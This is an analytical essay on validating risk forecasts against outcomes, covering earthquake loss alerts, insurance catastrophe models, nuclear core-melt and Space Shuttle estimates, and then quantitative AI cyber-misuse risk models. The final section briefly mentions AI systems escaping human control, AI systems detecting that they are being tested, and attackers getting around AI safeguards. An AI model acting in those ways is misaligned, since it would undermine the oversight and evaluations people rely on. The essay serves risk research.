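| Version of the alert | Right level | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Final | 9 | 6 | 1 |

Every incorrect alert was off by one level. The later versions did better, although with 16 alerts some of the improvement could be luck. The final alerts were too high more often than too low, which suggests but doesn't establish a bias towards overprediction. Corrette, Marano and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy Analysis of U.S. Geological Survey PAGER Alerts*, used data since 2010 and also found that forecasts improved as the shaking maps did. PAGER gave the right alert for most earthquakes with few deaths, and came within a factor of ten for those with many.

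Jaiswal and colleagues say that PAGER's estimates of economic losses appear to be too low and more uncertain than its estimates of deaths. They add that reliable figures for actual losses are scarce, and that the available figures sometimes seem biased.

Wald and colleagues traced the least accurate alerts mainly to errors in the hazard estimates. Roughly in order, these were a poor choice of ground-motion model, a wrong depth, a wrong location near a city, and too high an initial magnitude. After the 2011 earthquake at Van in Turkey, for example, PAGER's first alert was red for both deaths and losses. A day later, with better hazard data, the alert for deaths fell to orange, which matched the outcome. Estimates made within Turkey had been more accurate from the start, perhaps because local teams had better data on the earthquake and the buildings.

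The developers prefer a first alert that is too low to one that is too high. A low alert can be raised within minutes with little harm done, while a high one may set off an international response before anyone corrects it. This preference is sensible for an alert system, but probabilities that are deliberately set low are not calibrated.

Early death reports can also improve the forecast. *An efficient Bayesian framework for updating PAGER loss estimates* (Noh, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2021) combined these reports with PAGER's predictions for three earthquakes and reached the right alert level within the first day. However, when a forecast includes deaths already counted, its success is weaker evidence that the loss model is accurate.

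### Myanmar, March 2025

A magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck near Mandalay, Myanmar's second-largest city, at 12:50 p.m. on 28 March 2025. PAGER issued a red alert. An early version, which Malay Mail (2025) reported that day, gave a 35% chance of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths. Twelve hours after the earthquake, an update reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Shallow Epicenter Raises 35% Probability of Over 100,000 Deaths* was much gloomier:

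| Deaths | Probability in the update |
|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 6% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 22% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 35% |
| More than 100,000 | 36% |

By September, the AHA Centre, South-East Asia's disaster agency, had listed about 3,800 dead and 351 missing in its record *Myanmar, M7.7 Earthquake in Mandalay* (2025).

The earthquake's reported toll of 3,800 is only weak evidence against the forecast, which gave a 71% chance of more than 10,000 deaths. The percentages in the table match a lognormal distribution with a median of about 40,000 deaths and a logarithmic standard deviation of about 2.5. The middle two-thirds of that distribution runs from about 3,300 to 490,000 deaths. The reported toll is at the 17th percentile, so a toll this low or lower had about a one in six chance if the forecast was sound. The early version gave the correct band a probability of 35% and the update gave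 it 22%, so the outcome was only 1.6 times as probable under the early version as under the update.

A distribution this wide is hard to refute and of little help to an agency deciding how many field hospitals to send. It was still good enough to support a red alert, because even the update gave a 93% chance of at least 1,000 deaths, the threshold for that level.

The first hazard data for an earthquake like the one that struck Mandalay in 2025 are likely to be badly wrong. *Surface rupture and slip distribution of the 2025 Mw7.7 Mandalay earthquake* (2026) reports a rupture length of 475 km, which is 1.6 to 4.7 times what seismologists would expect for the magnitude. A forecaster who assumed a typical length would have missed violent shaking in towns far from the epicentre. Correcting the length should raise the predicted deaths and move the forecast further from the reported toll. If it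 does, the fatality rates for Myanmar may be too high, and the early forecast may have done well partly because those rates offset the underestimated rupture length.

CEDIM (2025), a German disaster research centre, made a separate forecast of about 18,000 deaths (range 5,600 to 45,000) and economic losses of 3 to 8 billion dollars. Pacific Disaster Center's *M7.7 Myanmar Earthquake* (2025) puts the damage at 11 billion dollars. CEDIM predicted too many deaths and too little damage. Adjusting the estimated shaking could not correct both errors, because stronger shaking increases both deaths and damage. CEDIM noted that the time of day may have saved lives, since an earthquake at night would have killed many more people.

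The outcome figures are uncertain too. The AHA Centre still listed 351 people as missing in September, but even if all of them died, the toll would be about 4,150, well below CEDIM's minimum of 5,600. The damage figure may be partly modelled, since the Pacific Disaster Center lists its own models among its sources.

### Türkiye and Syria, February 2023

The magnitude 7.8 earthquake of 6 February 2023 shows how far a forecast can miss when it models the rupture wrongly. Half an hour after the earthquake, QLARM, another system for estimating deaths, predicted 3,000 to 6,000 deaths, according to *Near-Real-Time Estimates of Fatalities Due to the M7.8 Earthquake*. QLARM modelled the earthquake as a single point, and the alert included a warning that this was a poor approximation. The rupture was long, so many people far from that point were close to the fault. The earthquakes that day killed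 close to 58,000 people in Türkiye and Syria, according to *Case Study · Türkiye · M7.8 + M7.7*, a page from Xpectral AI, a company that sells risk models. That is almost ten times the top of QLARM's range.

A first-day forecast by the risk analysis group Risklayer was closer but still too low. Charter97's *Experts* reports it as 11,400 deaths, with a range of 3,200 to 25,900.

Some of the shortfall may come from comparing a forecast for one earthquake with the toll of several. A magnitude 7.7 earthquake followed on the same day. In *U.S. Geological Survey's Hazard and Impact Assessment of the 2023 Türkiye Earthquake*, Wald, Quitoriano and colleagues (2023) say that aftershocks contributed substantially to the losses. They improved their estimates by using the strongest shaking at each place over the whole sequence. This method still ignores the damage that earlier shaking had done to buildings,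 which probably also caused problems in the Italian reconstructions.

More than six weeks after the earthquake, USGS (2023) published version 16 of its PAGER estimate. It gave a 36% chance of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths, the most likely band and the one that contained the actual toll. The toll was largely known by then, so this version can't count as a forecast. If nothing but the shaking map had changed since the first version, comparing the two would still show how much the early hazard errors affected the estimated losses.

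The percentages in version 16 imply a median of about 21,000 deaths, well below the toll from an earthquake that struck at 4:17 a.m., when most people were asleep indoors. In Myanmar, where the earthquake struck at midday, the median was well above the reported toll. Fatality rates that ignore the time of day would be expected to produce errors in these directions, and in 2010 USGS listed time of day as something still to be added. Two earthquakes are far too few to confirm this explanation, especially as neither toll was surprising given its forecast.

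### Commercial estimates

The most famous live estimate was for Hurricane Andrew in 1992. Fulcher and colleagues recount that within hours of landfall, the modelling firm AIR said insured losses could exceed 13 billion dollars, an unprecedented amount. The eventual figure was 15.5 billion. AIR was right about the scale of the loss when many insurers were not, although "could exceed" does not show how much higher AIR thought the loss might go. Fulcher and colleagues also report that modelled losses for Andrew and for the 1994 Northridge earthquake were inaccurate. They say modelling firms estimated total losses from the 1999 European windstorms Anatol, Lothar and Martin quickly and accurately, but did less well for individual insurers.

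AIR estimated losses of 3.5 to 11.5 billion dollars from the earthquake that hit Christchurch in February 2011, according to PropertyCasualty360. Wide as it was, this range did not include another estimate made at the time, of 12 billion. Much of the damage came from liquefaction, and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter later named Christchurch as a place where models had not allowed for how extreme a hazard could be.

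JLT Re, another reinsurance broker, compared live estimates with final losses for major hurricanes since 2004. Intelligent Insurer's *The accuracy of risk models is assessed in new JLT Re report* (2018) summarises the results. The models did fairly well for conventional storms with moderate wind losses but badly for Katrina, Ike and Sandy, where causes of loss that the models left out made up much, perhaps most, of the total. The estimates were usually much too low, except for the 2017 hurricanes, for which results were mixed. They did not clearly become narrower or more accurate as a storm went on.

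Sorting the storms this way makes the models look better than they were for anyone using them at the time. A storm counts as unconventional partly because its losses turned out to have unexpected causes, which insurers learn only afterwards. JLT Re's finding would be more useful if insurers could identify unconventional storms before landfall, for example from the forecast surge height and the coastal population. They could then widen the range of their loss forecasts for those storms.

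### Forecasts and outcomes

The table compares the live forecasts with later figures. Losses are in US dollars.

| Disaster and forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Did the forecast contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Andrew, 1992: AIR | Insured loss could exceed 13 billion | 15.5 billion | Yes, but it had no upper limit |
| Türkiye and Syria, 2023: QLARM | 3,000 to 6,000 deaths | About 58,000 | No, too low |
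| Türkiye and Syria, 2023: Risklayer | 3,200 to 25,900 deaths | About 58,000 | No, too low |
| Türkiye, 2023: Verisk | Economic loss above 20 billion | About 34 billion in direct damage | Yes, but it had no upper limit |
| Türkiye, 2023: Verisk | Insured loss above 1 billion | About 6.2 billion | Yes, but it had no upper limit |
| Myanmar, 2025: PAGER, early version | 1,000 to 10,000 deaths (35% chance) | About 3,800 reported | Yes |
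| Myanmar, 2025: PAGER, after 12 hours | More than 10,000 deaths (71% chance) | About 3,800 reported | No, too high |
| Myanmar, 2025: CEDIM | 5,600 to 45,000 deaths | About 3,800 reported | No, too high |
| Myanmar, 2025: CEDIM | Economic loss of 3 to 8 billion | About 11 billion | No, too low |

The ranges from QLARM, Risklayer and CEDIM, which cover only two earthquakes, all missed the actual losses. That is too few earthquakes to reliably measure how often such ranges fail, but the misses suggest that the forecasters made them too narrow. PAGER's much wider distributions fit the losses better.

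Verisk's figures come from its *M7.8 Turkey Earthquake* (2023), published eight days after the earthquake. Verisk said the insured loss was unusually uncertain and gave only a minimum of 1 billion dollars. This was correct, but the outcome was six times higher, and the minimum would also have been correct if the loss had been 50 billion. A forecast that gives only a minimum is wrong only if the loss is lower, so it should count for less than a range that contains the outcome.

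### Which forecasts, and which losses?

Even a long table of this kind could mislead, because firms have less reason to repeat estimates that were badly wrong. The Hurricane Andrew estimate is in the histories because it came out well and changed an industry. Firms can also choose which disasters to estimate, when to publish, and whether to give a range or a minimum. Verisk's public summary, for example, gives two minimums, and the detailed event files are available only to subscribers.

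PAGER leaves less room for this because it runs automatically on earthquakes worldwide. But it can issue more than a dozen versions of a forecast for one earthquake, and an evaluator can make the record look better by scoring only the last. Wald and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring both the first and final versions. For a fair record, an evaluator would decide beforehand which version to score, such as the latest one available an hour after each earthquake, and include every earthquake that met a stated threshold.

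A forecast also needs to be compared with the same kind of loss it predicts. PAGER considers only losses from structural damage, so it excludes deaths from tsunamis and landslides. Yet Jaiswal and colleagues plot its predictions against total reported deaths. Where a tsunami caused most of the deaths, PAGER would appear to predict far too few, even if its estimate of deaths from shaking was accurate.

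Definitions of financial loss vary just as much. AIR's range for Christchurch included damage to buildings and contents and direct losses from interrupted business. In Türkiye, the World Bank's figure of 34 billion dollars covers direct physical damage, whereas Verisk forecast economic losses, which may include more. Comparing Verisk's economic forecast with the insured loss of 6.2 billion dollars would wrongly suggest that the forecast was more than three times too high.

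### Does a poor live estimate mean a poor model?

Guy Carpenter's *Do Real-Time Event Loss Estimates Inform Model Fitness?* (2019) argues that an inaccurate live estimate need not mean the model is unfit. It also finds that live estimates are more often too low than too high, including the two largest modelling firms' estimates for US hurricanes. Some of the shortfall comes from things the models omit, such as surge, landslides or yachts. The paper argues that the rest comes largely from the conditions in which people make the estimates.

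In the first week or two, measurements of the hazard are sparse and contradictory. Surveyors see collapsed roofs but not the water inside the walls, and may be unable to enter the worst areas. Where no instrument recorded the wind or shaking, they infer it from the damage they can see. If they miss hidden damage, they will also underestimate the hazard, and the model will then underestimate the loss even if its vulnerability functions are correct. Guy Carpenter adds that updating the model won't remove these limits.

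The argument explains why the errors might be biased in one direction, which random mistakes in the hazard data would not explain. But some of the corrections it relies on are small. Guy Carpenter gives the example of Hurricane Michael, which hit Florida in October 2018. Six months later, the National Hurricane Center raised its estimate of the storm's wind speed at landfall from 155 to 160 miles per hour. In the US vulnerability function used for tropical cyclones, that change raises the predicted loss at the point of strongest wind by about 9%, which is too little to explain an estimate that was half the final loss.

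A modeller can test whether early hazard data made a forecast too low by rerunning the same version of the model with the final hazard map. If the predicted loss moves close to the claims, the early data caused the error. If it stays too low, the error more likely comes from the vulnerability functions, the exposure data or a cause of loss that the model leaves out. The test works only if the final map is based on instrument measurements. Guy Carpenter notes that modellers also fill gaps in their maps of past disasters by working backwards from damage, which would make the test partly circular, as it was at Le Teil.

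Success with the final map would still be weak evidence that the simulated storms behind the exceedance probability curve are realistic. Modellers adjust the map of each real storm to fit the observations, but they generate thousands of simulated storms by a standard procedure, so a fault in the map of one real storm may be absent from the simulated ones. Guy Carpenter, which sells tests of model suitability, recommends checking the simulated hazard directly, for example by comparing how often the model produces strong winds at Heathrow with the weather station's record.

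## Predicted and realised accident rates in nuclear power and spaceflight

PAGER's developers can test its alerts against new earthquakes every year, but engineers estimating the risk of a reactor meltdown in the early 1970s had no meltdowns to study in the type of reactor they were assessing. US commercial reactors of that type had run for only about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). By the rule of three, 200 reactor-years without a meltdown rule out only meltdown rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year.

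The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes two earlier attempts to fill the gap, both of which regulators considered useless. One used the scarce operating data and could show only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. The other combined judgement with failure data and gave probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶.

### Building a rate from the failures of parts

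The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the risk of reactor accidents from data on pumps, valves and operators, which fail often enough to provide data, unlike whole reactors. It combined these data using fault trees and event trees, two kinds of diagram that some AI risk models now borrow.

An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event tree. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path that ends in a meltdown, and adds up the paths:

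Meltdown rate = Σ (rate of initial failure) × (probability that the safety systems on that path fail)

Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the core then melts only if two emergency pumps both fail. Each pump fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000, and the expected rate is one meltdown per 10 million reactor-years. But if a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a maintenance mistake, the rate is about eleven times higher. Good data on single pumps would not reveal the error. The calculation also leaves out every path to a meltdown the analysts did not think of.

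The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at about a factor of five either way. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, an outside committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but criticised the summary for ignoring the uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary two months before half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted.

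### Core melts since 1975

The International Atomic Energy Agency counted 20,551 reactor-years of operation worldwide by January 2026. At the study's rate, about one core melt should have occurred in that time.

Sources differ on how many accidents occurred. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, lists two "major" accidents, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, and three "significant" ones, including Three Mile Island. It also mentions a partial core melt at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989 and three melted cores at Fukushima. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* lists ten events with core damage, counting Fukushima as one event.

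| Accidents counted | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Ratio to the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl and Fukushima | 2 | 1 in 10,300 | 1.9 |
| The same, plus Three Mile Island | 3 | 1 in 6,900 | 2.9 |
| The same, with Fukushima as three cores | 5 | 1 in 4,100 | 4.9 |
| The same, plus Greifswald | 6 | 1 in 3,400 | 5.8 |
| Visualizing Energy's list | 10 | 1 in 2,100 | 9.7 |

If the study's rate is right, the chance of three or more accidents is about 9%, so three would not be very surprising. The chance of ten or more is about 1 in 7 million. Fukushima should count as three accidents in a rate per reactor but as one event in a significance test, because a single tsunami disabled the cooling of all three reactors.

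The result also depends on which reactors are counted. The study covered American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl had a different design with no containment building. Roughly 100 US reactors running for 45 years give about 4,500 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the expected number of core melts over that period is 0.23, and the chance of at least one is about 20%. The only one was Three Mile Island, so the American record gives little reason to reject the estimate. The worldwide record mostly shows that the estimate was too low for reactors in general. A strict test would also leave out accidents and reactor-years from before 1975.

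In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) concluded that the true risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the prediction. The factor of 10 comes from the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. It deserves less weight than the factor of 4 because stopping the count soon after an accident makes the rate look higher.

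They also argue that only Fukushima came from a risk the study had modelled. The study left out the poor control-room instruments that misled operators at Three Mile Island, and mistaken actions like those at Chernobyl. Counting Fukushima alone gives a rate close to the prediction. These omissions help to explain the error, but people living near a reactor are exposed to the unmodelled accidents as well.

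### Combining the estimate with the record

Analysts don't have to choose between the model and the record. If accidents arrive independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe prior beliefs about the rate. A gamma prior with parameters a and b has a mean of a/b, and is worth about as much as having seen a accidents in b reactor-years. After k accidents in T reactor-years:

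Updated mean rate = (a + k) / (b + T)

Setting a = 1 and b = 20,000 makes the prior mean equal to the study's estimate. With three accidents in 20,551 reactor-years, the updated mean is 4/40,551, or about 1 in 10,000, with a 90% interval from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 5,200. With ten accidents, it is 11/40,551, or 1 in 3,700. Halving the weight of the prior (a = 0.5, b = 10,000) changes the two means to 1 in 8,700 and 1 in 2,900. The choice of which accidents to count therefore affects the result much more than the weight of the prior does.

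Counting three past accidents implies a 32% chance of at least one more in the next ten years at the 415 reactors now operating, while counting ten implies a 66% chance. The study's own rate would give 19%. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years from the historical record and warned that more than one could occur within a decade.

Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) did the update in the opposite order. They began with the operating record, including near misses, and then treated the Reactor Safety Study as the opinion of an expert whose credibility was uncertain. This lets critics and supporters of the study state how far they trust it and see how much the answer changes.

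### Did reactors become safer?

The industry replies that the accident rate should not be assumed constant, because operators and designers learn from each accident. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, formed as a result of Chernobyl (WANO, 2026), exists to share operating experience between plants. The World Nuclear Association cites upgrades to old reactors and a calculated frequency of large radioactive releases that is 1,600 times lower for reactors now under construction than for the first generation. The 1975 study also warned against applying its rate to the reactors of 2000, because new designs were expected to be safer.

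Some of this is surely right, but the factor of 1,600 comes from the same kind of calculation that the accident record is supposed to test. The NRC reanalysed the original study's two plants about 15 years later and found lower median core-damage frequencies. Changes to both the plants and the methods contributed to the drop, so a lower calculated risk does not measure how much safer a plant has become.

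The accident record weakly supports the industry's account. Two of the three best-known accidents happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years and only one in the 16,500 since. If the accident rate had never changed, at least two of the three would fall in that early period about 10% of the time, and placing the boundary just after the second accident exaggerates the contrast. Rose and Sweeting found few or no learning effects, depending on the database. They had to use lists from the Guardian newspaper and the researcher Benjamin Sovacool because the IAEA publishes no list of accidents.

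Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, concluded with very high confidence that the industry's estimates are inconsistent with the accident record, even after allowing for any reasonable variation in safety standards over time and between regions. That conclusion is plausible for claims about the whole history of nuclear power, but it doesn't establish the risk of a design that has barely operated. The World Nuclear Association estimates that the best operating plants have about one core-damage accident per million reactor-years. Supporting that estimate from experience would require about 3 million reactor-years without an accident, which would take today's number of reactors more than 7,000 years.

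### The Space Shuttle

NASA used mathematical risk analysis for the Apollo programme but dropped it because the results were unacceptably pessimistic, according to *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*. Engineers then designed the Shuttle without it.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the chance of main engine failure at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000 and management at 1 in 100,000.

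Before the first Shuttle launch, a safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature rockets, and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care. Each Shuttle had two such boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure on each flight. NASA officials objected that the record came from unmanned rockets and that a manned vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

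NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been 39%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. The 135 flights are enough to reject the managers' figure but too few to determine the true average risk, which could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 20 to 1 in 380.

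An average also hides large changes in risk over time. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's end-of-programme risk model to estimate the risk of earlier flights. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, repeats the figures reported by the newspaper Florida Today: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 at the end. Benjamin and colleagues give 1 in 12 for the first flight. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes.

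The redesign after Challenger cut the Shuttle's risk by about 40%. The risk later rose by about 80%, after NASA stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the external tank and more foam hit the Shuttle during launch. A limited analysis in 1998 had put the risk at 1 in 234. The changes made after foam destroyed Columbia cut the risk by about 35%.

If the reconstruction is right, the Shuttle had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 successful flights before Challenger. Those flights could not have shown that the Shuttle was safe in any case, because 24 successes are compatible with a risk of almost 1 in 8 per flight. NASA built the later model knowing about both accidents, so its agreement with them is not a successful prediction.

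Benjamin and colleagues used the reconstruction to estimate a margin for risks that analysts miss. They calculate that the actual risk before Challenger was about five times what a detailed analysis would have given. For other rockets, they compared early failure rates with later ones and found factors of about 10 for the Soviet Soyuz family, 3 for the American Atlas, and 1 for Delta, which reused a proven design and replaced its unreliable parts. A new design evidently needs some margin, but these factors vary too much for one standard multiplier to suit every system.

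### What near misses add

Accidents that require several failures usually have warning signs, and the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme searches the operating records of US plants for them. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, analysts calculate the probability that an event would have led to core damage, or how much a fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A fault counts as a precursor if it raised that probability by at least one in a million. The NRC's list for 2024 includes several emergency diesel generators that would not have worked, one because a failed gasket let oil leak.

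Adding up these probabilities gives an accident rate without any accidents:

Estimated rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

Here pᵢ is the probability that near miss i would have become an accident, and T is the number of reactor-years. Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years and have 20 near misses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a core melt. The estimated rate is 0.02/1,000, or 1 in 50,000 per reactor-year. The relative error from counting 20 events is about 22%, whereas a record of no accidents over the same period gives only an upper limit of 1 in 330 per reactor-year.

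The estimate is less precise than it looks, because the 20 events were observed but the 1 in 1,000 probability assigned to each comes from an event tree. If the cause of the first failure also weakens the remaining safety systems, the true probability could be 1 in 100, which would make the rate 1 in 5,000. The method also depends on plants reporting near misses consistently and on real accidents beginning in the ways analysts look for. Near misses are therefore much better evidence of how often the first safety systems fail than of how often the last one does.

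People can also count a near miss as a success. Before Challenger, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the Shuttle's boosters. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. Because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut a full radius deep, officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode and that nobody understood why the erosion varied between flights. Some measured erosion was twice what the fitted formula predicted.

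The definition of failure can also shift. US aviation regulators count a cracked turbine blade as a failure. After NASA found cracks in the Shuttle's engine blades, it began to count only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had failed. An analyst using NASA's definition would have left most near misses out of the record.

### Several teams, one plant

Where accidents are too rare to test an estimate, a second team can repeat the analysis. *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* (Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, 2017) reviews the evidence that such analyses are valid, including exercises in which several teams assessed the same facility. According to a summary by Merz and colleagues, the teams' estimates varied widely in every exercise, by up to several orders of magnitude.

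That spread is much larger than the error in the 1975 core-melt estimate, whichever count in the table is used. The Reactor Safety Study did well by comparison, though one study's result is weak evidence of how another team would have done. A company that commissions a single analysis never sees the spread, and the uncertainty range its analysts report may reflect uncertainty in the failure data but not in their choice of accident paths.

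Comparing the teams' trees branch by branch would show where they disagree, and some of those disagreements are about things engineers can test, such as how often a pump fails.

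## Testing AI risk models before the modelled catastrophe has happened

Some researchers now estimate harm from AI much as the Reactor Safety Study estimated the risk of meltdowns, by combining separate estimates for each step. Their most developed models estimate how much more damage hackers would do each year with an AI system's help. Hacking happens every day, so researchers can compare some parts of these models with data. But they also want to apply the method to catastrophes that have never happened, involving biological weapons or AI systems that escape human control.

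### What an AI risk model calculates

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a kind of attack.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for a world without AI.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that are relevant to them.
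5. Estimate how the quantities change as AI systems pass harder tests.
6. Combine the estimates, with their uncertainty, into a figure for yearly harm.

For attacks on computer systems, the calculation has four factors:

Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability that an attack succeeds is also a product, because an attack consists of several steps and fails if any step fails. The attack is like a single path through an event tree.

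Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year. An attack has five steps, each with a 60% chance of success if the previous one succeeded, so 7.8% of attacks succeed. If each success costs the victim 200,000 dollars, the yearly harm is about 31 million dollars. Now suppose AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to 30, the chance of success at each step to 70% and the damage per success to 220,000 dollars. None of these increases is larger than 50%, but the yearly harm more than quadruples, to 133 million dollars. Errors in the estimates multiply in the same way, so if the true chance at each step is 65% rather than 70%, the model overestimates the harm by 45%.

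Murray and colleagues ask experts for a range around each average, then simulate from those ranges to produce a distribution of yearly harm. This distribution shows how unsure the experts are about average yearly harm. Unlike a disaster modeller's loss distribution, it leaves out the variation from one year to the next. If an attack is expected once in 50 years, nearly every year has no loss, so a year without a loss would be only weak evidence against the model, even though it would fall outside the model's range.

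### Where the numbers come from

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. To model the world without AI, it uses statistics and case studies of past attacks. An expert reviewed each model.

The only direct measurements of AI are scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). For their October 2025 simulations, the researchers took the best scores to be 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. They also modelled an AI system that could solve every task.

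No data connect these scores to real attacks, so the researchers asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the connection. The question was roughly, "If an AI system can solve every task up to this one, how likely is an attacker who uses it to succeed at this step?" Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed. Each had to give 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and then revise them after a discussion.

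Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too long, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make those estimates in the role of five invented experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The researchers had both human and model estimates for the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities there were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human ones gave an increase in total risk that was in some cases more than ten times larger than the model's.

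In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected harm. In the other two it fell, partly because of how the language model expressed uncertainty. Suppose the most likely damage without AI is 2 million dollars, with a range of 1 million to 21 million. The researchers' formula for the mean, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6, gives 5 million. If the language model then estimates that the most likely damage with AI is 3 million, with a range of 2 million to 4 million, the mean falls to 3 million even though the most likely damage has risen.

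The largest increase was for amateur phishing, although neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this gap and advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Readers can find faults like these without any data on outcomes, which is a good reason to publish the calculations.

### Do the methods of disaster validation transfer?

Comparing a disaster model with past damage is informative if five premises hold:

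1. Comparable events recur.
2. People can measure the hazard separately from the damage.
3. People can count what is exposed.
4. Vulnerability changes slowly enough for old data to remain relevant.
5. Somebody records the outcomes.

Ransomware and phishing attacks recur far more often than earthquakes, so the first premise seems to hold for them, but the attacks change over time. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, used to encrypt its victims' data as well as steal it, and now increasingly only steals it. For attacks that have never happened, the number of past attempts is zero, and multiplying that by any effect of AI still gives zero. Disaster models also lack comparable events at the extremes, but seismologists can partly make up for this by combining records from hundreds of places where the same physics applies. Hackers and their targets may change faster than anyone can collect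 enough data.

AI modellers have one advantage on the second premise, because they can test an AI system before anybody uses it to do harm. However, some AI systems may detect that they are being tested, and a benchmark score is more like a fault's capacity to produce earthquakes than the shaking at a particular house. To measure the hazard in a real attack, an investigator would need to know which AI system the attackers used, for which steps, and how much it helped. Attackers don't publish this, and databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. Earthquake modellers have a milder version of this problem where there are no instruments to record the shaking, as at Le Teil.

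Exposure is easier to count for some AI risks than for others. Companies and power stations can be listed, and even if estimates of their value differed fourfold, the disagreement would be no worse than the one over German business assets. It is harder to list the ways they could be attacked. Murray and colleagues found 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and attack, and modelled nine scenarios. Adding up the harm from those nine therefore probably underestimates the total harm, even if each estimate is correct.

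The fourth premise fails most clearly. A house has much the same strength from one year to the next, but a company can repair a software flaw in a day. Murray and colleagues leave out new defences because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards. If attacks rise less than predicted, the cause could be better defences, working safeguards or an overestimate of what AI can do. Murray and colleagues recognise that AI ability and attack statistics are changing at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute a trend to AI.

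There are no outcome records for AI catastrophes, and those for cyberattacks are poor, probably worse than the flood claims at Lodi. Victims may not notice an attack or may hide it to protect their reputation, and attackers usually reveal only their successes. As AI becomes a normal part of hacking, attacks without AI will also become harder to find for comparison.

Together, the premises support limited tests of models for frequent cyberattacks, if the tests use recent data and allow for new defences, but not a test of a catastrophe model's total. Disaster modellers can't validate a 200-year loss from a few decades of claims either, but they can test the same model on smaller floods using measurements of the water.

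### Substitutes for a record of catastrophes

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this problem. They say the standard way to establish that a risk model is accurate is to compare it with observed outcomes, as is done with flood models. AI modellers can't do this because the catastrophes have not occurred, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the models. Near misses are also poorly documented, and even the cybersecurity data are bad.

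Estimates of England's average annual flood loss still differ several-fold after two decades of claims, so the contrast with floods overstates how well flood models have been validated. But the experts were right that AI modellers need other kinds of evidence, and they discussed several.

In a sensitivity analysis, researchers change one input at a time to see how much the result changes. If a large change in an input barely affects the result, an error in that input matters less. This helps researchers decide what to measure next, but it can't reveal what the model leaves out, such as dike breaches in the German flood model.

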